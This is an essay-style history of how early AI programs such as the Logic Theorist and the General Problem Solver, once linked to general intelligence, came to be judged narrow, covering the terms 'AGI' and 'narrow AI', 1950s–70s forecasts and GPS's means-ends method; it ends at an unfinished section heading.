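# How AI systems once taken as signs of general intelligence came to be judged narrow

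## What "general" and "narrow" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have written programs that proved theorems, played chess, answered questions in English or learned games by playing them. Many people, sometimes including the builders, took some of these programs for general intelligence or a large step towards it. People have since judged most of them narrow. Such a change of judgment is a reclassification, and it can apply to a system or a task. For example, chess was reclassified as a task when people stopped thinking that playing it well required a general mind.

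General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, unfamiliar ones included, without anyone rebuilding the system for each. A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do competently. These definitions are hard to apply, mostly because people have used "general" to mean at least three different things.

### Three uses of "general"

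A method can be general even if a program that uses it is narrow. Looking ahead through possible moves and replies works, in principle, for any two-player game with fixed rules and no hidden information, such as chess or checkers, but a program that does this may play only chess. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same gap in machine learning, where programs extract patterns from data. One type of algorithm can work for many kinds of data, but each trained system is specialized.

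A built system can be general in the sense that it performs many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do a variety of jobs, such as summarising text, generating images or writing code. The definition also covers models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules, because people can adapt them to various tasks. However, IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists AlphaFold, a similar program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. Such programs can be classed as general or narrow, depending on whether one counts the uses people find for them or the kinds of thing they compute.

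A system can also be general as a learner if it picks up new tasks by itself, even though it might be able to do very little at first. The researchers Wang and Goertzel, who helped found a field around this idea, define general intelligence as including the ability to generalize broadly to fundamentally new areas.

None of these properties guarantees another. A phone with thirty apps can perform thirty tasks, but a programmer has to write a new app before it can perform another. Bender makes the related complaint that using the term "AI" for protein folding, chess and translation makes it sound as if one flexible system does them all, when people built a separate system for each.

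A good score also doesn't show which sort of generality produced it. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that a system can pass a test by a method that works only for that test or by one that works much more widely, and the result looks the same. The logic is correct, but it justifies less scepticism than Roitblat draws from it. The more varied and unfamiliar the tests a system passes, the less plausible it is that the system uses a separate trick for each one.

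### How wide is wide enough?

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction with updates up to 2026, distinguishes four meanings of "general". In the first, a general system can solve all problems. Wang calls this naive and says no researcher in the field has ever proposed it. In the second, the system can solve every problem that humans can solve. This is the common meaning today, and it makes language models look like the right approach. In the third, the system can solve every problem that any computer could solve. This meaning has an exact mathematical form in AIXI, a theoretical agent that no one can build because its calculations are uncomputable. In the fourth, the system only has to be able to try any problem it can represent, with no guarantee of success.

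One objection to the idea of general intelligence comes from the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, no optimization method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) concludes from this that definitions of AGI that claim true generality fail, and adds that humans are not truly general either. The theorem rules out the first of Wang's readings. It is a much weaker objection to the others, because the problems anyone cares about are a small and highly structured part of all possible problems, and one method can be better than another on that part.

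Human intelligence is not fully general, and people who want to build general systems accept this. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel observe that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. They infer that human intelligence is "not all that general".

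If no system is perfectly general, then generality is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized an earlier scheme for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general". They proposed five levels instead, the highest being the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Levels suit the history better than two categories because many of the programs in it could do more than one thing but far less than everything, so neither category clearly fits them.

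### Breadth is not level

A system's breadth, or how many things it can do, is separate from how well it does them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn from a mass of text to predict the next word) were the reverse, barely articulate but general. A chess program that improves from club player to world champion is better at chess but no broader.

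*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions from the literature, one of which expresses the distinction between general and narrow as two measures. "Generality" is how an agent's successes are distributed over tasks, and "capability" is the difficulty it reaches on average. Under one of several competing definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human generality and capability. Goertzel conceded in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the term has no precise, broadly accepted definition, and much of the disagreement over whether current models qualify comes from this.

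### Where the words came from

The oldest of the paired terms, "strong" and "weak" AI, originally described views about computers and minds, not the breadth of a system's abilities. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "weak" or "cautious" AI for the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, and "strong" AI for the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle introduced strong AI in order to attack it, with the story of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding any Chinese.

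Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI is separate from the distinction between general and narrow AI. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his hamburger. The program was very narrow, yet its admirers made the strong claim that it understood the stories. By Searle's argument, a machine that could do every job on earth would still understand nothing, so it would be general but weak.

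The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in practically any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. The definition therefore requires human-level ability as well as breadth. Gubrud added that these systems need not be conscious, which sets Searle's question aside.

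Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the phrase was later invented again. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which they thought too provocative. Goertzel emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper some years afterwards.

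Other versions exist. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) gives the credit jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, have Voss and others introducing "General Artificial Intelligence" in 2002. Goertzel's version seems the best of these, since it is the most specific and since Goertzel uses it to disclaim an honour that people keep offering. (Memory is fallible even so: Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang to 2006, while the dblp bibliography has Pennachin and Goertzel under 2007.)

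The origin of the term "narrow AI" is the least clear. Jiang and colleagues repeat the usual account, that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil introduced it in 2005 to mark a contrast with AGI. But Goertzel recalls that when the book needed a title, Kurzweil was already contrasting "narrow AI" with "strong AI", not with AGI. And in a 1991 interview that TechRadar resurfaced, Kurzweil spoke of systems that emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". The phrase probably spread in 2005, but the idea behind it is much older.

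Goertzel disliked Kurzweil's pairing for two reasons. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which is an odd word for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Searle had also already given "strong AI" a meaning. Goertzel slightly misstates that meaning as the idea that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it had one. Searle was arguing against the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind, regardless of how the system behaves.

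### Reading the 1950s in later words

"AGI" is a retronym, like "acoustic guitar", a term that was needed only after electric guitars appeared. According to Wang, many in the field regard AGI as the original AI, renamed to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the name "AI". Wang dates that takeover to the 1970s and 1980s, while Roitblat says it had happened by the end of the 1960s. On either account, the field had no standard pair of terms for general and narrow AI when the early programs were written.

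This makes it easy to attribute claims to people who never made them. Jiang and colleagues list the General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s as unsuccessful attempts at AGI, a term their builders could not have used. Pennachin and Goertzel grant that the General Problem Solver handled some simple puzzles, but object that these "are not really general problems", because the program did no learning. They are right about what the program lacked, but they judge it as a general learner, when its name most naturally refers to a general method.

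The field's founding document, the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, can be read as a plan for general intelligence or as a collection of separate projects. In the proposal, which Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reproduces, the organizers conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. For the summer itself, they hoped to make a significant advance on "one or more" of a list of problems, including language, concept formation and self-improvement. Pennachin and Goertzel say that AGI was the field's original focus, while Bender sees the proposal as a wrapper for diverse projects, written with the funder in mind. According to *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, many of those who came to Dartmouth balked at the name "artificial intelligence".

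Some researchers were already thinking about breadth in the 1950s. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who built several of the first AI programs, explicitly forecast that the range of problems machines can handle would come to match the human range. Roitblat presents this as a definition of general intelligence, but it was not quite that, because Simon and Newell were predicting what machines would later be able to do. Modern terms can describe what an old program could do, but only people's own words can show what they claimed for it.

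### Four kinds of reversal

The plainest kind of reversal occurs when builders say their system is general, or on the way to being so, and they or their successors later withdraw the claim. Pennachin and Goertzel describe Cyc in roughly these terms. Douglas Lenat began the project in the 1980s to create true AI by writing down all of common sense in formal logic, and they say it ended up with a useful database and a specialized reasoning engine. But Pennachin and Goertzel had a rival system to promote, and a team can drift away from an aim without retracting a claim.

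Sometimes people misjudge what a task requires. Roitblat cites Douglas Hofstadter, who argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. The programs that did win searched a tree of moves and countermoves. This counts as a reversal even if nobody called those programs general, because the belief about chess changed. Such a reversal can be hard to distinguish from the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The difference is whether people learned something about how the task can be done or merely lost interest in it.

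A learning method can also be general even though each system it produces is narrow. In 2015 DeepMind showed that a single learning algorithm could master dozens of Atari video games. But the algorithm had to train a new network for each game, and a network that was good at one game was useless at the next.

The last kind is the reverse, in which something that looked narrow turns out to be general. Predicting the next word is as specific a task as playing chess. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that it is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the resulting models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. How general they are remains in dispute, but they clearly do far more than complete sentences.

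A case can belong to two kinds at once. If nobody at the time thought a system was general, there has been no reversal, even if later writers often list it among the failures.

### The main systems by date

- 1956: the Logic Theorist, by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, proves theorems in symbolic logic.
- 1957: the same three start on the General Problem Solver, which applies one method to puzzles and proofs.
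- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to sort patterns.
- 1959: Arthur Samuel of IBM describes a checkers program that improves with practice.
- 1966: Joseph Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA, which keeps up a typed conversation with a few simple rules.
- About 1970: Terry Winograd's SHRDLU follows English instructions about a table of simulated toy blocks.
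- 1970s: MYCIN, at Stanford, recommends treatments for bacterial infections from rules supplied by doctors.
- 1982: Japan launches the Fifth Generation project.
- 1984: Lenat starts Cyc.
- 1992: Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learns strong backgammon by playing against itself.
- 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess.
- 2011: IBM's Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!*
- 2015: DeepMind's DQN learns Atari games, with separate training for each.
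- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at Go.
- 2017: AlphaZero masters chess, Go and shogi by one method, again with separate training.
- 2020: OpenAI's GPT-3 takes on new language tasks from a few examples in its input.
- 2022: DeepMind's Gato handles hundreds of tasks with a single network, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, in which a team at Microsoft sees "sparks" of AGI.
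- 2026: OpenAI releases Astra and, as Musser reports, says that AGI may have arrived or be imminent.

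## What was claimed for the first AI programs

The usual account is that early researchers hailed their first programs as general intelligence and later had to retract the claim. Checking this account requires separating what they claimed about existing programs from what they predicted about future machines, and the two often appear in the same paragraph.

### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Newell, Simon and Shaw took its problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logical axioms.

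The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first tried substitution, checking whether it could turn an axiom or earlier theorem into the target by replacing variables with other expressions. One axiom, for example, is that "p or p" implies p. Replacing p with "not p" shows that "not p or not p" implies "not p". *Principia* defines "a implies b" as "not a, or b", so "not p or not p" means "p implies not p". This proves that if p implies its own negation, then p is false.

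If substitution failed, the program looked for a different problem to solve. To prove q, it could find a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and then try to prove p. To prove "p implies r", it could find "p implies q" and then try to prove "q implies r". It listed these subproblems and worked through them in order until it found a proof or reached its limit on effort. Newell and Simon called such methods heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but don't guarantee an answer.

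The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried from *Principia Mathematica*, according to *Executable Archaeology* by Moews and Shrager (2026), who got the 1956 code running on a modern computer. For one theorem it found a shorter proof than the published one, and Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him. On each theorem the program could use all the earlier ones in the book, including any it had failed to prove.

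Edward Feigenbaum, then a student in Simon's class, recalled Simon telling the class in January 1956 that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". No computer had yet run the program, the Logic Theorist. Moews and Shrager describe how Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted out its steps by hand. A computer running the program produced its first proof in August.

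In print, Newell and Simon were much drier. Their 1956 paper, *The Logic Theory Machine*, describes a "complex information-processing system" that can discover proofs in symbolic logic. They presented it as part of a plan to build and study "a substantial variety of such systems", which suggests that they didn't expect one program to do everything. They disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and preferred "complex information processing", according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*.

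Newell, Shaw and Simon drew conclusions from the Logic Theorist mainly about people. Their *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) offered an account of the processes that people use to solve problems and the mechanisms that carry them out. In *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir of his colleague, Simon called the early programs steps towards understanding the human mind and wrote that Newell spent years on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept them from becoming a wholly general theory of it. The three researchers wanted the theory to be general, but they never claimed that the Logic Theorist could do anything except logic.

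### The 1957 talk

Simon was less restrained in a talk on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical planning, such as scheduling a factory. The journal *Operations Research* published the talk as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

Simon and Newell argued that operations research had dealt only with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's important decisions don't fit that description. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for instance, has to find the right words and has no formula for a good policy. Simon and Newell thought heuristic programs would let computers handle such ill-structured problems too.

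Simon told the audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans". But the long extracts from the talk on the blog Conversable Economist also include qualifications that people who quote it usually leave out. Simon said that researchers knew how to program such problem solving "at least in a limited area", and he warned that successful examples were "still very few". Those he listed were all separate programs: one told the letter A from the letter O, another designed small electric motors, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and the Logic Theorist proved theorems.

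Breadth came in only when Simon turned to the future. His forecast that machines would come to match the human range of problems had no date beyond "a visible future". He did give ten years for four narrower predictions:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
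- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, where Newell also worked, attacked the talk almost at once. His *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* mockingly advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Bellman also thought it "irresponsible" to say that existing machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

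This reply shows that "think" was meant literally. Simon and Newell's claim about existing machines is close to what Searle later attacked as strong AI. But it did not cover how many tasks any one program could do, since a machine could literally think and still be limited to one subject.

Simon never gave up the four predictions. In 1964, with three years to go, he told *Fortune* magazine that they still looked justified (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). In an e-mail exchange about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That description is generous, since the chess prediction came true thirty years late.

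### Minsky and Good look ahead

Marvin Minsky of MIT, the other researcher most often quoted as an example of early overconfidence, was rather dismissive of existing programs in his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a visitor to Earth who has heard about wonderful mechanical brains and goes looking for them. The visitor finds a few machines proving theorems "of rather undistinguished character", some that occasionally beat their designers at games, and some that can tell hand-printed letters apart. Later in the paper, Minsky admitted that "we have not yet seen much in the way of intelligent activity in machines".

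Minsky also doubted that any one simple mechanism would be enough for a general problem-solving machine. He expected such a machine to need many different mechanisms arranged in hierarchies. Still, he thought people were about to enter an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate.

Other statements by Minsky appear in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, which drew on many of the original sources. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people "in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. The phrase is still used today, but he applied it to machines that nobody had built. In 1967 he predicted more definitely that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of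 creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Just before this prediction, he had listed what programs could already do and called it "the beginnings".

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted dates and revised them several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989, provided that people built one within a century at all. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would arrive before the end of the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

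Good's dates were wrong, but he didn't base them on the achievements of game-playing programs. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was to make a machine with as much potential intelligence as a small lizard, which would be "totally unable to play draughts" (checkers). He thought that getting from there to the equivalent of a human baby would mostly be a matter of expense, and that someone could then educate the machine. Good cared about general learning and thought that skill at particular tasks could come later.

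### Two famous quotations

The best-known forecast of the period is Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote it alone as an example of overconfidence, as in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Muehlhauser found that the surrounding passage is about which jobs people would still have. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, so a surgeon who is also the fastest typist in the hospital should still leave the typing to someone else. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve handling rough, unpredictable surroundings, and some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

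Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't so clear that Simon was predicting human-level machines. I think this is a little too generous to Simon.

The principle of comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so it limits which jobs machines would take over, not which they could do. Simon's technological forecast was as bold as it sounds, and it was wrong. However, it referred to "machines" in the plural, so a different machine for each job would have satisfied it.

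The second quotation is much less reliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months its powers would be "incalculable".

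Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser cites a history by Pamela McCorduck, which reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the Shakey project, said that the team was changing computer systems when Darrach visited and never showed him a demonstration. Yet Darrach's article opens with him following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

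The quotation predicting three to eight years is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed. He denied it, and although he had a reputation to protect and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal, his earlier predictions support the denial. Burck reported in 1964 that Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, and in 1967 Minsky himself wrote "within a generation". A forecast of three to eight years would have been a sudden and very large change of mind.

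Darrach's own description of Shakey is a better example of hype about an existing machine. He called it the first electronic person and wrote that its computer "demonstrates that machines can think". In the same article, he mentioned that Shakey understood about 100 words of English.

### How widely people shared the optimism

The earliest known survey of experts dates from 1972, near the end of this period. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or close to machine intelligence, when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results:

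| Expected arrival | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

Darrach had written that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among researchers, but only about a quarter of respondents to the 1972 survey expected human-level machines within 20 years. The survey doesn't measure what the field thought in 1960, and some respondents may have become more cautious since then. Still, more than half expected such machines within 50 years, so the optimists were not a tiny fringe.

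For the earlier years there are only statements by individuals, many of them cautious. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

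In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, considered the worry that machines might become smarter than people and take over. Judging from existing machines and "the difficulty of programming problems of any generality", he thought this was a long way off, if it ever happened. He still expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years.

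At a 1961 panel, optimists about AI failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. John McCarthy, who had named the field, told Pierce that his picture of computers was out of date. Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

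Some of the caution came from people who built the programs. By 1964 Samuel's checkers program regularly beat him, but he told Burck that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do a "detailed but unimaginative analysis". Burck found that researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about both what they had done and what they expected to do.

Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. Most early publications gave no timetable, and the collection of published forecasts he examined includes only five made by early AI scientists before 1971. He also guesses that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s, his views would probably have been closer to Shannon and Pierce's than to Simon and Minsky's. This guess deserves less weight because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome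 was foreseeable once one knows it. Muehlhauser acknowledges this problem when discussing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 critique impressed him.

### How much of the story survives

Simon did claim in public that existing machines could think, and he and Newell defended the claim in print. Some people also forecast that machines with abilities as broad as a human's would arrive within decades, although the most extreme such forecast is probably not genuine and many experts expected a much longer wait.

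None of the statements by Simon, Newell or Minsky describes the Logic Theorist, or any other program on Simon's list, as having a wide range of abilities. Their mistake was to underestimate the distance between those programs and general ones. Simon based his ten-year predictions on the few programs he had described and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", but progress on harder problems was slower. The judgment of the Logic Theorist therefore changed only modestly. It was still considered an early step toward general intelligence, but one further from that goal than its builders had thought.

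The program that the same three researchers began in 1957 is the best candidate for an exception, because they named it the General Problem Solver.

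## The General Problem Solver and the work left to its users

Newell, Shaw and Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) partly because the Logic Theorist could only do logic and partly because it didn't do logic the way people do. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, describe how the team compared the older program with records of people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems. People tended to choose a step because it would bring them closer to the goal. The team wanted one program that would solve problems this way in many subjects, and they had a first flowchart by October 1957.

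### The method

GPS uses means-ends analysis, in which it finds a difference between the present state and the goal and picks an action to reduce it. Laird and Rosenbloom's example is a trip from an office in Pittsburgh to one in Menlo Park, California. The difference is more than 2,000 miles, and flying is the best way to reduce a difference of that size. But the traveller must first get to the airport and buy a ticket. These become new problems, and the same method applies to each.

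The program needs a description of the starting state and the goal, and a set of operators, which are actions that change one state into another. It also needs a way to detect differences between states, and a table that lists the operators that might reduce each kind of difference. It then works with three kinds of goal:

- **Transform one state into another.** The program compares the two and stops if they match. Otherwise it picks the most important difference and sets up a goal to reduce it.
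- **Reduce a difference.** The program looks in the table for a relevant operator and sets up a goal to apply it.
- **Apply an operator.** If the present state meets the operator's conditions, the program applies it and carries on from the new state. If not, the unmet condition becomes a new difference to reduce.

Goals can therefore nest inside other goals. When one fails, the program goes back and tries another operator.

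Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, follows a run on the small logic problem of turning "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The parts are in a different order, and one expression has an "implies" where the other has an "or". Three rewriting rules are enough to solve it: swapping the two sides of the "and", replacing "not-P implies Q" with "P or Q", and swapping the two sides of the "or". The computer took 35,592 cycles to convert the problem into internal form before GPS started work on it.

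### A river crossing

This version of GPS could handle only one other kind of task, the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and someone has to row it on every crossing. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries there.

Slightly simplified, the method works as follows. Everyone is on the left bank and should be on the right, so the program looks for a crossing that takes people to the right. Sending two missionaries would leave one missionary with three cannibals, so the program rejects that and sends two cannibals. It then tries to send more people, but the boat is on the wrong side. The boat's position becomes the difference to reduce, and one cannibal rows back. The program returns to the goal it had put aside, and the full solution takes 11 crossings:

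| Crossing | Who crosses | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 cannibals go | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals |
| 2 | 1 cannibal returns | 3 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 cannibal |
| 3 | 2 cannibals go | 3 missionaries | 3 cannibals |
| 4 | 1 cannibal returns | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals |
| 5 | 2 missionaries go | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals |
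| 6 | 1 missionary and 1 cannibal return | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal |
| 7 | 2 missionaries go | 2 cannibals | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal |
| 8 | 1 cannibal returns | 3 cannibals | 3 missionaries |
| 9 | 2 cannibals go | 1 cannibal | 3 missionaries, 2 cannibals |
| 10 | 1 cannibal returns | 2 cannibals | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal |
| 11 | 2 cannibals go | nobody | everyone |

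Crossing 6 is the awkward one because it takes two people back to the bank they are trying to leave. The boat can carry one or two missionaries, one or two cannibals, or one of each. Three of these five loads would get a missionary eaten at this point, and sending two missionaries back would undo crossing 5, so the only useful load is one missionary and one cannibal.

Before any of this can start, a person has to supply:

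- a way of describing states that keeps the number of each kind of person on each bank and the position of the boat, and leaves out everything else
- the starting state and the goal
- the five loads, with the conditions for using each
- a test that rejects any crossing after which someone gets eaten
- a routine that compares two states and picks out the differences that matter
- an order of importance for those differences
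- the table linking each difference to the crossings that might reduce it
- routines for reading the problem in and printing the result

Newell's guide has entries for 18 such lists and routines, for anyone adding a new type of task. The person who prepared the missionaries puzzle had already reduced its story to a counting problem. The program then had to choose among crossings, keep track of its goals and back out of dead ends. This took little work, since the rules allow only 16 reachable arrangements of people and boat.

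People had to do this preparation for GPS only once for each type of task. With the logic part in place, for example, a user could pose any number of logic problems. The core of the program, which contained nothing specific to logic or the river puzzle, took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The logic part took 2,100 and the river puzzle part 900, so most of the program was common to both.

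GPS worked with the material for only one type of task at a time, and switching to another type cleared out the old material to prevent interference. This ruled out transfer, the use of what was learned on one task to do better on another.

### From two tasks to eleven

George Ernst, working with Newell at Carnegie, tried to widen the range of tasks GPS could handle. Their paper *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) is about how to describe tasks to the program. Their book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), which began as a 1966 thesis, covers 11 kinds of task. Several are puzzles: the missionaries and cannibals, a father and two sons crossing a river, the Tower of Hanoi (moving discs between pegs), measuring water with jugs, turning over three coins, and getting a monkey to some bananas. The others are the bridges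 of Königsberg, continuing a series of letters, parsing a sentence, symbolic integration, and proving a theorem in predicate logic.

For each task, someone had to write a new set of states, operators, differences and connections. Ernst and Newell also had to extend the notation for these descriptions. In symbolic integration, for example, the goal is any expression without an integral sign, so the user can't state it as a single expression. The program therefore had to accept goals stated as conditions.

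Ernst and Newell tried to make GPS more general without losing the modest problem-solving power it already had. They found that these aims conflict. A notation has to be flexible enough for people to state many kinds of problem in it, but regular enough for the program to find differences and choose relevant operators. The more kinds of description the notation allowed, the harder it was for the program to use them.

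The 11 tasks are good evidence that one method can apply to very different subjects. They are much weaker evidence that GPS could have handled an unfamiliar task without being rebuilt, an ability that general intelligence requires, because its makers kept modifying the program to fit the tasks they had chosen.

Researchers in the 1960s tested a program on a puzzle about a monkey and some bananas, even though the Logic Theorist had already proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the field's priorities changed in the middle of the decade. The first programs had each done one difficult thing, but none could do the trivial things that people call common sense. Many researchers turned from power to generality, and small artificial puzzles that would once have seemed insignificant became useful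 for studying everyday reasoning. By about 1975 interest had shifted again, to large practical problems.

### Why the problems stayed small

Another reason to choose easy problems was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences of operators as the sequences get longer. If a program has 10 operators to choose from at every step, there are 10 possible sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and 10ⁿ of n steps. A computer that could check a million sequences a second, far more than any machine of the 1960s, would get through all the 10-step sequences in under three hours, but the 20-step sequences would take about three million years.

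Means-ends analysis helps by ruling out most of the choices. If a good table of connections leaves only two operators worth trying at each step, searching 20 steps takes about a second, 40 steps nearly 13 days, and 60 steps more than 36,000 years. A heuristic that reduces the choices at each step makes longer searches practical, but the search time still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

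How much the search shrinks depends largely on the person who set up the problem. Laird and Rosenbloom discuss a puzzle that Newell and Simon studied, in which DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT and each letter stands for a different digit. The ten letters can be assigned digits in 3,628,800 ways, or 362,880 once the solver is told that D is 5. In the last column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0, and 40,320 assignments remain. Another column is O + E = O, which works only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and the column to its right carries a 1. T is already 0, so E must be 9, and 5,040 assignments remain.

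A program can make these deductions only if its operators add up columns and its states keep track of carries. If the operators just try digits for letters, the program has to search through far more possibilities. Whoever chooses the states and operators has therefore done much of the solving, and Laird and Rosenbloom acknowledge that GPS never addressed how to choose them.

Memory also limited the program. Newell's guide gives 100 to 150 words of storage for each goal and at most 16,000 words of working space, enough for about 100 to 160 goals before the program had to use auxiliary storage. The University of Texas' *Problems with GPS* adds two problems that more memory would not have solved. The difference between the present state and the goal can be a poor guide to action. For example, knowing that you want checkmate doesn't tell you how to open a game of chess. Goals can also conflict,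 as in "Climb Mt. Everest and live to tell about it", so that achieving one undoes another.

### McCarthy's verdict

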